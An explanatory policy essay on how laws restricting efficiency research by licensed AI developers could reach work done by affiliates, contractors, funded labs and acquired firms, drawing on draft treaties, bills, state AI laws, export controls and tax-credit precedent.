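# How rules on licensed AI developers could cover research they fund, commission, acquire or adopt

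## Why a rule on licensed developers needs a boundary

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. People who want to slow AI development by law often target training compute because the most advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas. A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute. For example, it might prohibit any company from training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

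Such a ceiling limits the operations but not the model performance a developer gets from them. Researchers keep finding efficiency methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. Some proposals would therefore restrict efficiency research along with compute. The restriction could apply to everybody or only to licensed developers, the companies holding the official permission that would be required to train models above a set size. In the second case, university laboratories and small firms would stay free to work on what they liked.

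Under a rule that binds only licensed developers, a company that may not do a piece of research can still pay someone else to do it, buy the firm that has already done it, or read about it. Hardly anyone has written about how far an AI rule should cover research done outside the company. Most of the evidence comes from AI bills, one draft treaty and older laws whose drafters faced the same problem.

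### How efficiency methods weaken a cap

Suppose the cap stands at 10^26 operations and a model with a certain level of performance takes 2 × 10^26 to train. No one may lawfully train that model. If a developer then finds a method that halves the compute needed, it can reach the same performance with 10^26 operations and may train the model. It has bought no extra chips, and an inspector who counts operations will find no violation.

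Effective compute is the usual measure of this change. It equals training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen baseline:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

At the cap, one halving gives 10^26 × 2 = 2 × 10^26. If several halvings combine fully, *k* of them give 10^26 × 2^k, so three give eight times the cap. In practice they may combine less well, since two methods can remove the same waste, and a method that works on small models may do little for large ones.

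A limit on training computation can leave little room for efficiency gains, as the best-known draft treaty shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit training above 10^24 operations and to require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed limit. If the computation needed to train a model of that quality halved twice, it would fall to the limit. Scher and colleagues themselves expect models trained at their threshold to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes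 effect.

A regulator could respond by lowering the cap. To hold effective compute at 10^26 after one halving, it would have to cut the permitted training compute to 5 × 10^25. The draft treaty lets its technical body update the thresholds, and the head of that body may make emergency changes that last up to thirty days before the governing council has to approve them. But the regulator has to know the efficiency gain to calculate the new cap, and a developer with a secret method has a strong incentive not to disclose it. The lower cap would also restrict companies that do not have the method. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says the draft restricts some research as well as large training runs because better algorithms and hardware make it steadily easier to train a dangerous model.

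### Rules about subjects and rules about companies

A content-based rule applies because of what the research is about, whoever does it. An actor-based rule applies because of who does it.

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research by its content, so it treats a professor and a company with a billion-dollar data centre the same way. It exists in more than one wording. In the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, paragraph 1 designates five subjects as restricted research. One of them is any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise the models' capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Under paragraph 2, an international agency classifies restricted research as either controlled or banned. States must monitor controlled research and open it to the agency's review. They must not conduct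 banned research, and must prevent "any entity" within their jurisdiction from conducting it.

The November 2025 report has a narrower text. As MIRI quotes it, the restriction covers training methods for general-purpose systems that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems", along with methods that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence. It is unclear whether halving the computation required would count as dramatic, and this matters because small gains accumulate. Seven successive halvings, even if none is dramatic alone, would cut the requirement by a factor of 128. A training run just under 10^22 operations, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, could then match one that used to need more than 10^24.

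ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed a content-based rule for Britain with a different structure. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would create offences that any "person" can commit, defined to include individuals, companies, partnerships and unincorporated associations. The bill sets no numerical compute cap, but ministers would have to list compute as a "precursor resource", and the suppliers they designate would have to record who receives it, how much and, where known, for what purpose. It would also be an offence to engage intentionally in a "precursor accelerant", a technical objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only accelerant the bill names is automated AI research and development, meaning work to let AI systems carry out AI research with material autonomy.

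Efficiency research by people is therefore not an accelerant under the bill as drafted. A group that builds AI agents to find efficiency methods, without anyone approving each stage, comes much closer to committing the offence. Ministers could add efficiency research to the list through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. A separate offence covers activities designed to facilitate the development of a superintelligent system, and a prosecutor might apply it to some efficiency work without new regulations.

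The main argument for regulating companies rather than models comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They criticize legal triggers based on a model's training compute, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning and by using more compute to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold.

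It is also hard to decide which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute lost when a run fails and restarts. Their hardest case concerns efficiency. A covered model discovers a powerful new design, and the developer uses it to train a second model below the threshold. They ask whether the second model is covered because its design came from the first, and whether it matters if human researchers also did much of the work.

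Their remedy is to regulate large developers as businesses, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or on compute. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Once a company meets the trigger, a regulator can look at its conduct as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms, without having to decide which model descends from which. Financial and insurance law already works this way because risky products in those industries change faster than statutes.

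Ball and Ramakrishnan make a strong case about whom to regulate, but it gives less support to a limit on research. They don't propose such a limit, and they leave the substance of the duties open. A spending test identifies the company but doesn't settle whether a rule covers a separate laboratory that the company pays. The puzzle about the second model arises here with people instead of models, because it is unclear when an outsider's discovery counts as the developer's own.

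There are still good reasons to prefer an actor-based rule for efficiency research. An efficiency method does not advance the most capable models until somebody with enough chips uses it, so it makes sense to aim the rule at the few companies that have those chips. Those companies can also lose their licences if they break the rule. A content-based rule has to reach every competent researcher in the country, and Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, to verify theirs. It also restricts what private citizens may find out and publish. MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that doctrine is compatible with free speech. If Anyone Builds It recounts that a chance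 to decide came in 1979, when a publication planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case as moot.

An actor-based rule can slow the companies at the frontier, but however it is drafted, it cannot stop unlicensed companies from reaching the frontier of a few years earlier. Suppose a licence is required from 10^25 operations and training runs are capped at 10^26. A company that trains just below 10^25 needs no licence, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Once the compute needed for a given capability has halved four times, that company can match a run that once took about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above the cap.

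### The state of the law

Licensed AI developers appear to exist only in proposals so far. No law in force appears to require a licence to train AI models above a set size, or to restrict research because it makes training more efficient. This conclusion is based on the state of the proposals, not on a survey of every country's statutes. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models but does not require them to hold a licence before training. In the United States, Congress had done little to rein in the industry as of September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

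The closest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before development and win approval before public deployment. That requirement would be close to a licence. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since called for a narrower bill in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI.

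The bill's full text is now public as Senate bill S. 5493. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) gives the clearest account of the wording, though it is hostile to the bill. By that account, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, among them the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The prohibition applies to AI systems, so it reaches research that builds or pays for such a system. It would not cover a halving method written up by human engineers, because the method is not a system, though it could cover an AI that finds such methods by itself.

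The pause might reach further if "development" includes the research that comes before a training run. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, doesn't define the word or mention efficiency research. Reason also points to a difficulty with "greatly". In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research, and Reason considers it debatable whether a doubling meets that standard. A method that halves the compute needed would raise the same dispute over the treaty's word "dramatically".

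The British bill is also only a proposal. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described it and the American effort as part of a wider movement among lawmakers. ControlAI's text is written as an Act of 2026 that would take effect three months after Royal Assent, but it bears no bill number or record of a reading in either House. It is evidence of how campaigners would draft such a law, but not of what Parliament would accept.

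### What the drafter has to define

An actor-based rule on efficiency research needs to define the person it binds, the activity it covers, the link between an outsider and that person, and the exceptions. These elements are easy to confuse, and a gap in one often looks like a gap in another.

The rule binds the licensed developer. Licensing gives the regulator a list of names, but it does not settle whether the rule covers only the company named on the licence or its whole corporate group, including any affiliate. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it.

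The activity is what the developer may not do. Even an actor-based rule must define it partly by the content of the research, because a licensed developer does many kinds of research and the rule restricts only some of them. Covered research is the efficiency research that the rule restricts when a licensed developer does it. The two wordings of Article VIII give a range for that definition, from any gain in efficiency to a dramatic fall in the compute required. The drafter must also decide whether the activity includes only research or also adoption, which means using a method in the developer's own training or operation of models, wherever the method came from.

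Rules that bind only licensed developers need an attribution test, a legal test for treating an outsider's research as the developer's own, whereas rules that bind everyone largely don't because they already cover the outsider. Article VIII, in the website version, forbids states to assist banned research and lists forms of assistance, including funding, procuring, hosting, supervising and publishing. The British bill comes closer to an attribution test, in a clause written for another purpose. Under that clause, whether somebody abroad is engaging in activities in the United Kingdom depends on whether that person "directs, controls or materially influences" them. A court may consider funding decisions, the power to authorise or end a project, who allocates staff and computing power, and who sets the technical objectives. With "the developer" in place of the person abroad, the clause would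 serve as a first draft of an attribution test.

Proposals differ sharply in the exceptions they allow. The report's Article VIII, as MIRI describes it, expressly permits research that neither advances AI towards superintelligence nor undermines verification, as well as narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. ControlAI's bill is stricter about intentional development of superintelligence, and provides no defence for work done as an adjunct to research for other purposes. Efficiency research makes the choice of exceptions difficult, because a technique that lets a developer train a stronger model under the cap may also let a hospital run a small one cheaply.

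### One method by seven routes

The following example tests these definitions. A licensed developer trains its models at a cap of 10^26 operations. Someone discovers a change to the training procedure that halves the compute needed and works at full scale. This would clearly be covered research if the developer's own employees had done it. Nobody else in the example holds a licence. The method can reach the developer in seven ways.

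| Route | Who finds the method | How it reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Engineers on the developer's payroll | They build it into the next training run |
| Affiliate | A research company with the same parent | It passes the method on within the group |
| Contractor | An outside firm that the developer pays for the work | It delivers the results under the agreement |
| University grant | A professor whose laboratory takes the developer's money | The laboratory shares or publishes its findings |
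| Acquired start-up | A small team, before it had any dealings with the developer | The developer buys the company or hires the team |
| Licence | An independent company that keeps the method secret | It sells the developer permission to use it |
| Public paper | A stranger | The developer's engineers read it |

Every route affects the cap in the same way. The developer still performs 10^26 operations, but its effective compute rises to 2 × 10^26. Someone who cares only about the resulting model's capability has no reason to treat the routes differently.

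A rule on licensed developers needs a boundary because the choice of verb changes which research it covers. The simplest wording would be "A licensed developer shall not conduct covered research." This clearly applies to the developer's own staff. It probably misses an affiliate, which is a separate company in law, and whether it covers a contractor depends on whether a company "conducts" research it pays others to do. Adding "commission" would cover the contractor. Adding "fund" would cover university grants, perhaps including a gift with no conditions to a professor who chose the topic alone. Adding "acquire" could cover research the developer obtains by buying a start-up or taking a licence, but that research was finished before the developer became involved, and nobody broke any rule in doing it.

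Only a rule on adoption would cover the public paper, because the developer did not ask for the work or pay for it, and may never have heard of the person who did it. Such a rule would also cover the other six routes, since the developer gains nothing until it uses the method, and the regulator would not have to trace where the method came from. But it would bar a licensed developer from using a technique that any unlicensed competitor is free to read about and try.

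## Which companies count as the licensed developer

Large AI developers tend to be corporate groups with subsidiaries and powerful shareholders, and some have a non-profit parent. A ban on the licensed company covers its research division, whatever name the division uses, because it is part of the same legal person. To cover the rest of the group, drafters usually add the word "affiliate", whose scope depends on how the statute defines control.

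### Three approaches to control

Two state laws already define an "affiliate" by control, whether direct or through intermediaries: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but neither restricts research. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, explains that New York rewrote its Act in March 2026 largely on the Californian model. The new text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

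Neither law defines control. New York can fill the gap more easily, because the office that will run its Act has the power to make rules. Cooley notes that California's law gives no similar power to the agency in charge. Leaving control undefined does little harm in a transparency law, where a mistake means some paperwork for a company. It would do more harm in a research ban, because a company has to know whether the ban applies before it starts a project.

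Under Ball's draft federal statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, one entity controls another if it owns or controls at least 25 percent of the voting interests, has the right to appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence". Ball wrote this definition for a transparency law, and in the draft's opening findings he prefers tort law to licensing, so he has not endorsed using the definition in a licensing scheme.

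American export controls take a third approach, based on ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply. In September 2025, the Bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. A significant minority stake or a shared director is a "red flag" that requires the exporter to investigate further, but it does not itself trigger the restrictions.

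The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule is still useful as a model because the threshold comes from Treasury sanctions that companies have followed for years.

### Counting affiliates without binding them

The two state laws count a developer's affiliates only when measuring its revenue. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's legislators first set this threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to objections, according to the Assembly Committee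 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year and its sister company earns $400 million. Together they pass $500 million, so the developer counts as large and must publish and follow a safety framework. The sister company's revenue counts towards the total, but the company has no duties under either Act. It has never trained a frontier model, and the obligations all apply to developers, in words such as "a large frontier developer shall".

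A research limit that copied this structure would fail at once. If the statute said that a large frontier developer shall not conduct covered research, a sister company could hire the developer's efficiency team to continue the work. The limit needs a separate sentence about affiliates. For subsidiaries, the simplest version would be: "A licensed developer shall not conduct covered research, and shall ensure that no person it controls conducts it." This puts the duty on the licence holder, which can give its subsidiaries orders and has something to lose if they disobey.

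Revenue is also an odd measure of whether a laboratory is large. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little stays below $500 million unless an affiliate's revenue takes it above that threshold. Its status could then depend on whether a rich investor counts as an affiliate. New York's original Act avoided this problem by basing its test on compute costs, which had to exceed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million in total. Ball instead uses research spending, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years. His draft adds together the spending of "affiliates under common control", which is a drafting error because, read strictly, the phrase covers sister companies but not parents or subsidiaries.

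New York's Act comes closer to binding a group of companies, because its definition of "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies planned and trained a model together, a regulator could argue that they were one developer. The phrase would also be useful in a limit on research, although the Act doesn't specify what evidence would show that companies acted together.

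### A chain of part-owned companies

Suppose a licensed developer owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 30 percent of a research firm. All the shares carry votes. The research firm discovers a method that halves the compute needed for training.

One way to test the link is to follow control down the chain at Ball's threshold of 25 percent. The developer's 60 percent gives it control of the holding company, whose 30 percent gives it control of the firm. The developer therefore controls the firm indirectly, and the rule applies. The other way is to multiply the stakes:

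0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

At 18 percent the developer falls below the threshold, and the same research is outside the rule.

The test should follow control through each company in the chain rather than multiply the ownership percentages, which gives only the developer's share of the research firm's profits. A developer that owns 60 percent of a holding company can decide how that company casts all of its votes in the research firm. The holding company's other owners are entitled to part of the profits but can't block the developer's decisions. Ball's draft refers to direct and indirect control, which suggests following the chain, but a research limit should state the method explicitly.

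The export-control rule also follows the chain of ownership, with a threshold of 50 percent. It would cover the holding company but not the research firm. However, it adds stakes together, so if the developer bought another 20 percent of the firm in its own name, the total would be 30 + 20 = 50 percent and the rule would cover the firm, even though the developer's share of the profits would be only 38 percent.

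Under the state laws, whether a holding company with 30 percent of a firm controls it would depend on who owned the other 70 percent. The holding company might win every vote if the rest were spread among thousands of small shareholders, but it could hardly be said to control the firm if one other company owned the rest. A fixed threshold of 25 percent covers the firm in both cases.

The error grows with each link in the ownership chain. Four links of 25 percent each would all pass Ball's test, yet the developer would be entitled to only about 0.4 percent of the last company's profits, and a single owner with 75 percent could outvote it at every stage. It would be better to presume control when a stake is between 25 and 50 percent, and let the company rebut this by showing that somebody else runs the firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own rule has similar flexibility. A committee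 can exclude an affiliate that poses little risk, and can list a company individually when ownership falls below 50 percent.

### Investors, founders and non-profit parents

The leading AI laboratories have unusual ownership structures, and the definitions produce different results for them. The table applies each definition to current cases and two hypothetical ones. It applies the 50 percent threshold both to a developer's owners and to the companies it owns, although the export-control rule extends only from a listed owner to the companies it owns.

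| Relationship | Control left undefined (California, New York) | Ball's draft | Ownership of at least 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: about 26 percent of OpenAI, appoints its board | Very probably an affiliate | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Microsoft: about 27 percent of OpenAI | Uncertain | Affiliate, if the shares carry ordinary votes | Not an affiliate |
| Anthropic's trust: elects most directors, no economic stake | Very probably an affiliate | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
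| Anthropic's founders' company: 50.1 percent of general votes, no economic stake | Very probably an affiliate | Affiliate | Depends on whether votes count as ownership |
| Amazon and Google: 14.7 and 13.7 percent of Anthropic, generally without votes | Probably not | Only through controlling influence | Not an affiliate |
| Joint venture that a developer and a partner own equally | Uncertain | Affiliate of both | Affiliate of both |
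| Cloud supplier with an exclusive contract and no shares | Probably not | Only through controlling influence | Not an affiliate |

The OpenAI figures come from Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), which notes that only the Foundation appoints the board, although its stake is slightly smaller. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also describes the non-profit as controlling the business. A test that counted only ownership would miss the body with the clearest power over OpenAI's research.

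Anthropic is a harder case because it separates votes, board seats and money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares went on public sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company set up by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust nor that company has any economic rights. Anthropic therefore has two controllers under Ball's definition but none under an ownership test based on economic stakes, even though Nasdaq's rules treat it as a "controlled company". Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed, so the arrangement is now in effect.

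The filing's strategic partners hold a class of shares that generally has no votes. Before the share sale, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) calculated from the filing that Amazon and Google would together own about 28.4 percent of Anthropic. The final figures may differ slightly because the shares sold for more than the filing assumed. If a drafter changed Ball's "voting interests" to "ownership" and added investors' stakes together, Amazon and Google would cross his 25 percent line without gaining any votes.

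Investors can also supply money without increasing their shareholding. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a contract capped Google's stake at 15 percent, and that Amazon held part of its investment as notes convertible into shares on undisclosed terms. Under Google's later purchase agreement, if the full purchase would take Google over an ownership limit, it would invest the remaining money through a note. A statute that measures ownership should specify whether convertible notes count as shares already issued. Otherwise, a company could hold its stake at 24 percent indefinitely while keeping the right to acquire more shares.

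When two companies own equal shares of a joint venture, a threshold of "at least 50 percent" makes the venture an affiliate of both, while "more than 50 percent" makes it an affiliate of neither. When three companies own equal shares, each one's third is enough to meet Ball's test but not the export-control test, unless all three are licensed developers and the rule adds their stakes together. Joint ventures are an obvious way to do shared research, so the rule should cover any venture in which a licensed developer can approve or veto the research programme.

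Cloud suppliers show the limits of tests based on ownership. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes's report on the filing. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. A supplier with an exclusive contract could have even more leverage, because the developer could not easily train a model elsewhere. But the power to raise prices or withhold chips is different from the power to choose research projects. "Controlling influence" should cover a supplier only if the contract lets it direct what the developer studies, or lets the developer direct what the supplier studies. The British bill's list of factors would help a court distinguish commercial leverage from control over research.

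### Whether the rule should run upwards

A rule that covers only a developer and its subsidiaries is easy to escape. The developer's parent can do the research itself, or set up a sister company to do it. The developer owns no shares in the sister company and is connected to it only through the parent, so the rule has to trace ownership up to the parent to cover the sister company. The same is true when an individual owns both a developer and a private research firm. New York's Act would treat both the owner and the firm as affiliates of the developer, because its definition of a person includes individuals. Ball's draft defines an affiliate as an "entity", which would probably cover the firm but not the owner.

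American law already takes parent companies into account for some purposes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule of November 2026 on data centres that supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. It applies if the customer, or the customer's "ultimate parent company", has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. But under that rule, the parent's location serves only to classify the customer. A research limit would also have to restrict the parent itself, since a subsidiary cannot give its parent orders.

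An affiliate test set at 25 percent of the votes could extend a ban too widely. If Microsoft's 27 percent stake made it an affiliate of OpenAI, a ban attached to OpenAI's licence could stop efficiency research in every part of Microsoft. Through common control, the ban would also cover any other company in which Microsoft had a quarter of the votes. Two rival laboratories with the same 25 percent investor would become affiliates of each other, even though neither controlled the other. The problem is smaller for non-profit parents, but a ban that covered the OpenAI Foundation might affect what it could fund. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes.

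Such a wide rule would also be unstable. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 10 percent of the enlarged company, and Microsoft bought none, Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 to 24.3 percent. The ban would then stop applying to all of Microsoft, even though the two companies' work together had not changed. Other investors would presumably ask for non-voting shares from the start to avoid the ban.

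A narrower upward rule seems better. The full ban should apply to anyone who holds a majority of the developer's votes or can appoint a majority of its board, and to the other companies that person controls. A large minority investor should remain free to do efficiency research for its own products, but not to do it for the developer or pass the results on. This rule would cover less, and it relies on the regulator detecting transfers between companies that may share offices, software and staff. But a company would not lose its freedom to do research because of an investment that gave it no say over the developer.

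The regulator would also need to know who the investors were. New York will require large developers to file a statement of ownership. A private company must name everyone with an interest of 5 percent or more, but a public company only has to name those with 50 percent or more, so Anthropic's statement would not have to name Amazon or Google.

### Splitting up to escape

Critics of rules based on company size say that developers will restructure to avoid them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a developer that splits its research spending among several new companies so that none reaches the threshold. They answer that existing law already addresses this tactic, citing veil piercing, substantive consolidation, the integrated enterprise test and the common-control tests of banking law. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

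Adding up a group's spending works well against the groups it was meant to catch, those that try to stay below a spending threshold. A licensed developer has no reason to look small, because it needs its licence to train large models. It would instead keep the licence in one company and move its efficiency researchers to another. Adding up the group's spending does nothing about this, because the developer already admits that it is covered.

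Being able to see evasion does not help a regulator much. Before the Affiliates Rule, export restrictions on a listed company did not cover foreign affiliates that were "legally distinct" from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew that listed companies could set up new affiliates to get round the restrictions, and it published one rule after another to add them by name, but each new affiliate was outside the restrictions until the Bureau acted. A regulator with five or ten AI developers to watch would have an easier job, but it would still need a rule that the new company had broken.

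Veil piercing lets a court disregard a company's separate existence and hold its owners liable for what it owes, usually because they dominated it and abused the corporate form. It generally works only if the company itself is liable. If the ban binds only the licensed developer, a subsidiary that does the research has broken no law, so there is no liability to impose on its parent. A court might be persuaded to treat the subsidiary's research as the parent's own, but a drafter should not rely on that. Judges tend to read prohibitions that carry penalties narrowly, and they would have good reason to do so when the prohibited activity is research.

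Substantive consolidation is even less useful. It lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies so that their creditors share one fund, but it doesn't determine what each company was allowed to do.

Courts use the integrated enterprise test in employment law to decide whether separate companies are one employer. They look at common ownership, common management, how far the operations are interrelated, and who controls labour relations. The test would suit AI licensing well if control of research replaced control of labour relations. Shared computing clusters, shared code and researchers who move between the companies would be evidence that the split was artificial. However, the result depends on weighing many facts after the event. Employers can tolerate that uncertainty because the usual consequence is a claim for money, but a research director needs to know before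 a project starts whether it is legal.

Banking law fits best. The Bank Holding Company Act, the American statute on companies that own banks, defines control much as Ball does. A company has control if it holds 25 percent of a class of voting shares, controls the election of most directors, or has a controlling influence. The Act applies in advance and also limits the other businesses that a bank's parent may run, so there is precedent for restricting a parent company's activities. The Federal Reserve decides whether a company has a controlling influence, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. Ball's draft omits this step, but a research limit should include it so that a company with a small stake would learn that the ban covered it before it could be punished.

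A determined developer can get around even a good definition of control. It could spin off its efficiency team as a new company, keep 20 percent of the shares, appoint no directors and sign a contract to be the new company's only customer. The regulator could still try to use the contract to prove controlling influence. If the developer then sold its 20 percent, the two companies would have no common owner and would be linked only by the contract.

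## Research done by contractors

When only a contract links a developer to its spun-off efficiency team, the rule needs a test for whether the team's research counts as the developer's. The test should look at the contract and at what the two companies do under it. It must also handle ordinary contract research, where a developer hires a firm it never owned.

A developer clearly commissions research when it orders an efficiency method and pays for the work by the hour. The word is harder to apply if the supplier thought of the project, or if the developer promises to pay only for a method that works.

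### What could connect the work to the developer

A direction test treats research as the developer's if the developer decides what the contractor studies. This is close to the everyday meaning of having somebody do a job for you. It is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer that wants a particular method has to tell the contractor. But customers often direct their suppliers to some degree, so the test could also cover ordinary purchases. A developer that merely asks for cheaper training software has set an objective, even if it is a vague one.

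Under a financial risk test, research counts as the developer's if the developer would lose money when it fails. A developer that pays the contractor's salaries whatever the result is buying research. If it pays only for a working method, it is buying a product, and the contractor does the research at its own risk. A lawyer can usually tell from the contract who bears the risk before the work starts, but the parties can also write the contract to get the result they want.

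The drafter could instead base the rule on who owns the results or may use them. This fits the purpose of the limit fairly well, since a developer gains nothing from a method it can't use. However, many companies can hold a right to use the same method, so a supplier that licenses its software to a thousand customers would count as doing research for all of them.

A benefit test is based on whom the contractor began the work for. It protects a firm that follows its own business plan, which seems fair, but it depends on the firm's motives, which can be mixed. A small firm may start a project for itself while also hoping that one rich developer will buy the result.

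### The British clause as an attribution test

Clause 38 of ControlAI's bill covers people who act in the United Kingdom from abroad. Adapted to a research limit, it would read: "A licensed developer conducts research if it directs, controls or materially influences the research, or causes somebody to carry it out." As in the original clause, a court would consider funding, the power to approve or end the project, the allocation of staff or computing power, and the choice of technical objectives.

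This test depends mainly on who directs the research, with money as one sign of direction. It works well for the efficiency team that the developer spun off. If the developer approves the team's yearly plan, lends it chips and can cancel its contract, every factor indicates that the developer directs the research, regardless of the payment terms.

The factors are less useful for ordinary suppliers. Many service contracts let the customer cancel, so the power to end a project is weak evidence. Control over computing power is better evidence, because whoever supplies the chips for large experiments can decide which experiments take place. But a company that rents chips to anyone also allocates computing power, without caring what its customers study. The best evidence is probably who set the technical objectives, if they are specific enough to identify covered research.

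"Materially influences" is too broad for this purpose. A large customer influences its suppliers' research just by being likely to buy the results. "Causes" may be broader still, and the list of factors doesn't apply to it. A developer might cause a dozen firms to start work by announcing that it would buy any method that halved its training compute.

The clause's breadth does less harm in the British bill, where the activities are already offences for anyone who carries them out. Under an actor-based rule, the contractor's research is lawful, but the clause would make the customer guilty of an offence for it.

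Rules about helping someone else break the law, such as clause 22 of the bill, which covers individuals who share responsibility for another person's offence, do not work here because the contractor has committed no offence. Veil piercing fails for the same reason. The statute therefore has to treat the research as the developer's own.

Ball's draft covers contractors in a more limited way, by including "contracted services" in the research spending that decides whether a developer is large. A company therefore can't get below the threshold by outsourcing the work, but this affects only who has duties under the draft. Ball's definition of a developer is more useful here, because it covers a company that "performs or directs" the training of a model. The same wording would make a short direction test for research, narrower than clause 38.

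### Payment and rights in the research tax credit

The United States has given companies a tax credit for research since 1981, so its tax authorities and courts have had to decide whose research it is when one company pays another to do it. They look at who bears the financial risk and who has rights to the results.

Treasury regulation 1.41-2(e), in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, covers the company that pays for research. Its payment counts as contract research only if the parties agreed to it before the work began, the work is on the payer's behalf, and the payer bears the cost even if the research fails. The work is on the payer's behalf if the payer has a right to the results, even if others have one too.

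A second regulation, 1.41-4A(d), covers the company that does the work. The eCFR lists it under *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, but courts still apply its test to later years. The company can't claim the research tax credit for work that somebody else has funded. If it keeps no substantial rights in the results, the regulation treats the work as fully funded by the customer. Experience gained from the work isn't a substantial right. Payment that depends on the research succeeding doesn't count as funding.

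The leading case on risk is *Fairchild Industries v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 1996). Fairchild agreed in 1982 to develop a training aircraft for the US Air Force under a contract with more than 1,000 pages of technical specifications. The Air Force had to pay only for items it accepted. It advanced money as the work went on, but Fairchild would have had to return the advance for any item that failed. The court held that the Air Force had not funded the research. It considered who would bear the cost of failure under the contract and disregarded how likely failure was. The Air Force eventually paid $120.6 million of the $216 million that Fairchild spent on development.

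A direction test would probably have given the opposite answer, since the Air Force had specified the aircraft in great detail. The direction test looks better for a research limit. Under the *Fairchild* approach, a developer could order an efficiency method, advance the money for the contractor's salaries and still say that the research was not its own, as long as the contractor had to repay the money if it found nothing. A small contractor with no other assets could not repay, so the developer would bear the loss despite the contract.

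Avoiding a test based on risk need not cost much. Suppose the research costs $8 million and has an 80 percent chance of success. A developer could pay $8 million whatever happens, or it could promise $10 million for a working method and nothing otherwise:

0.8 × $10 million = $8 million

The expected payment is the same. The contractor would want extra pay for taking the risk, but a rich developer could afford it. Under the tax regulation, the work counts as contract research by the developer only with the first contract.

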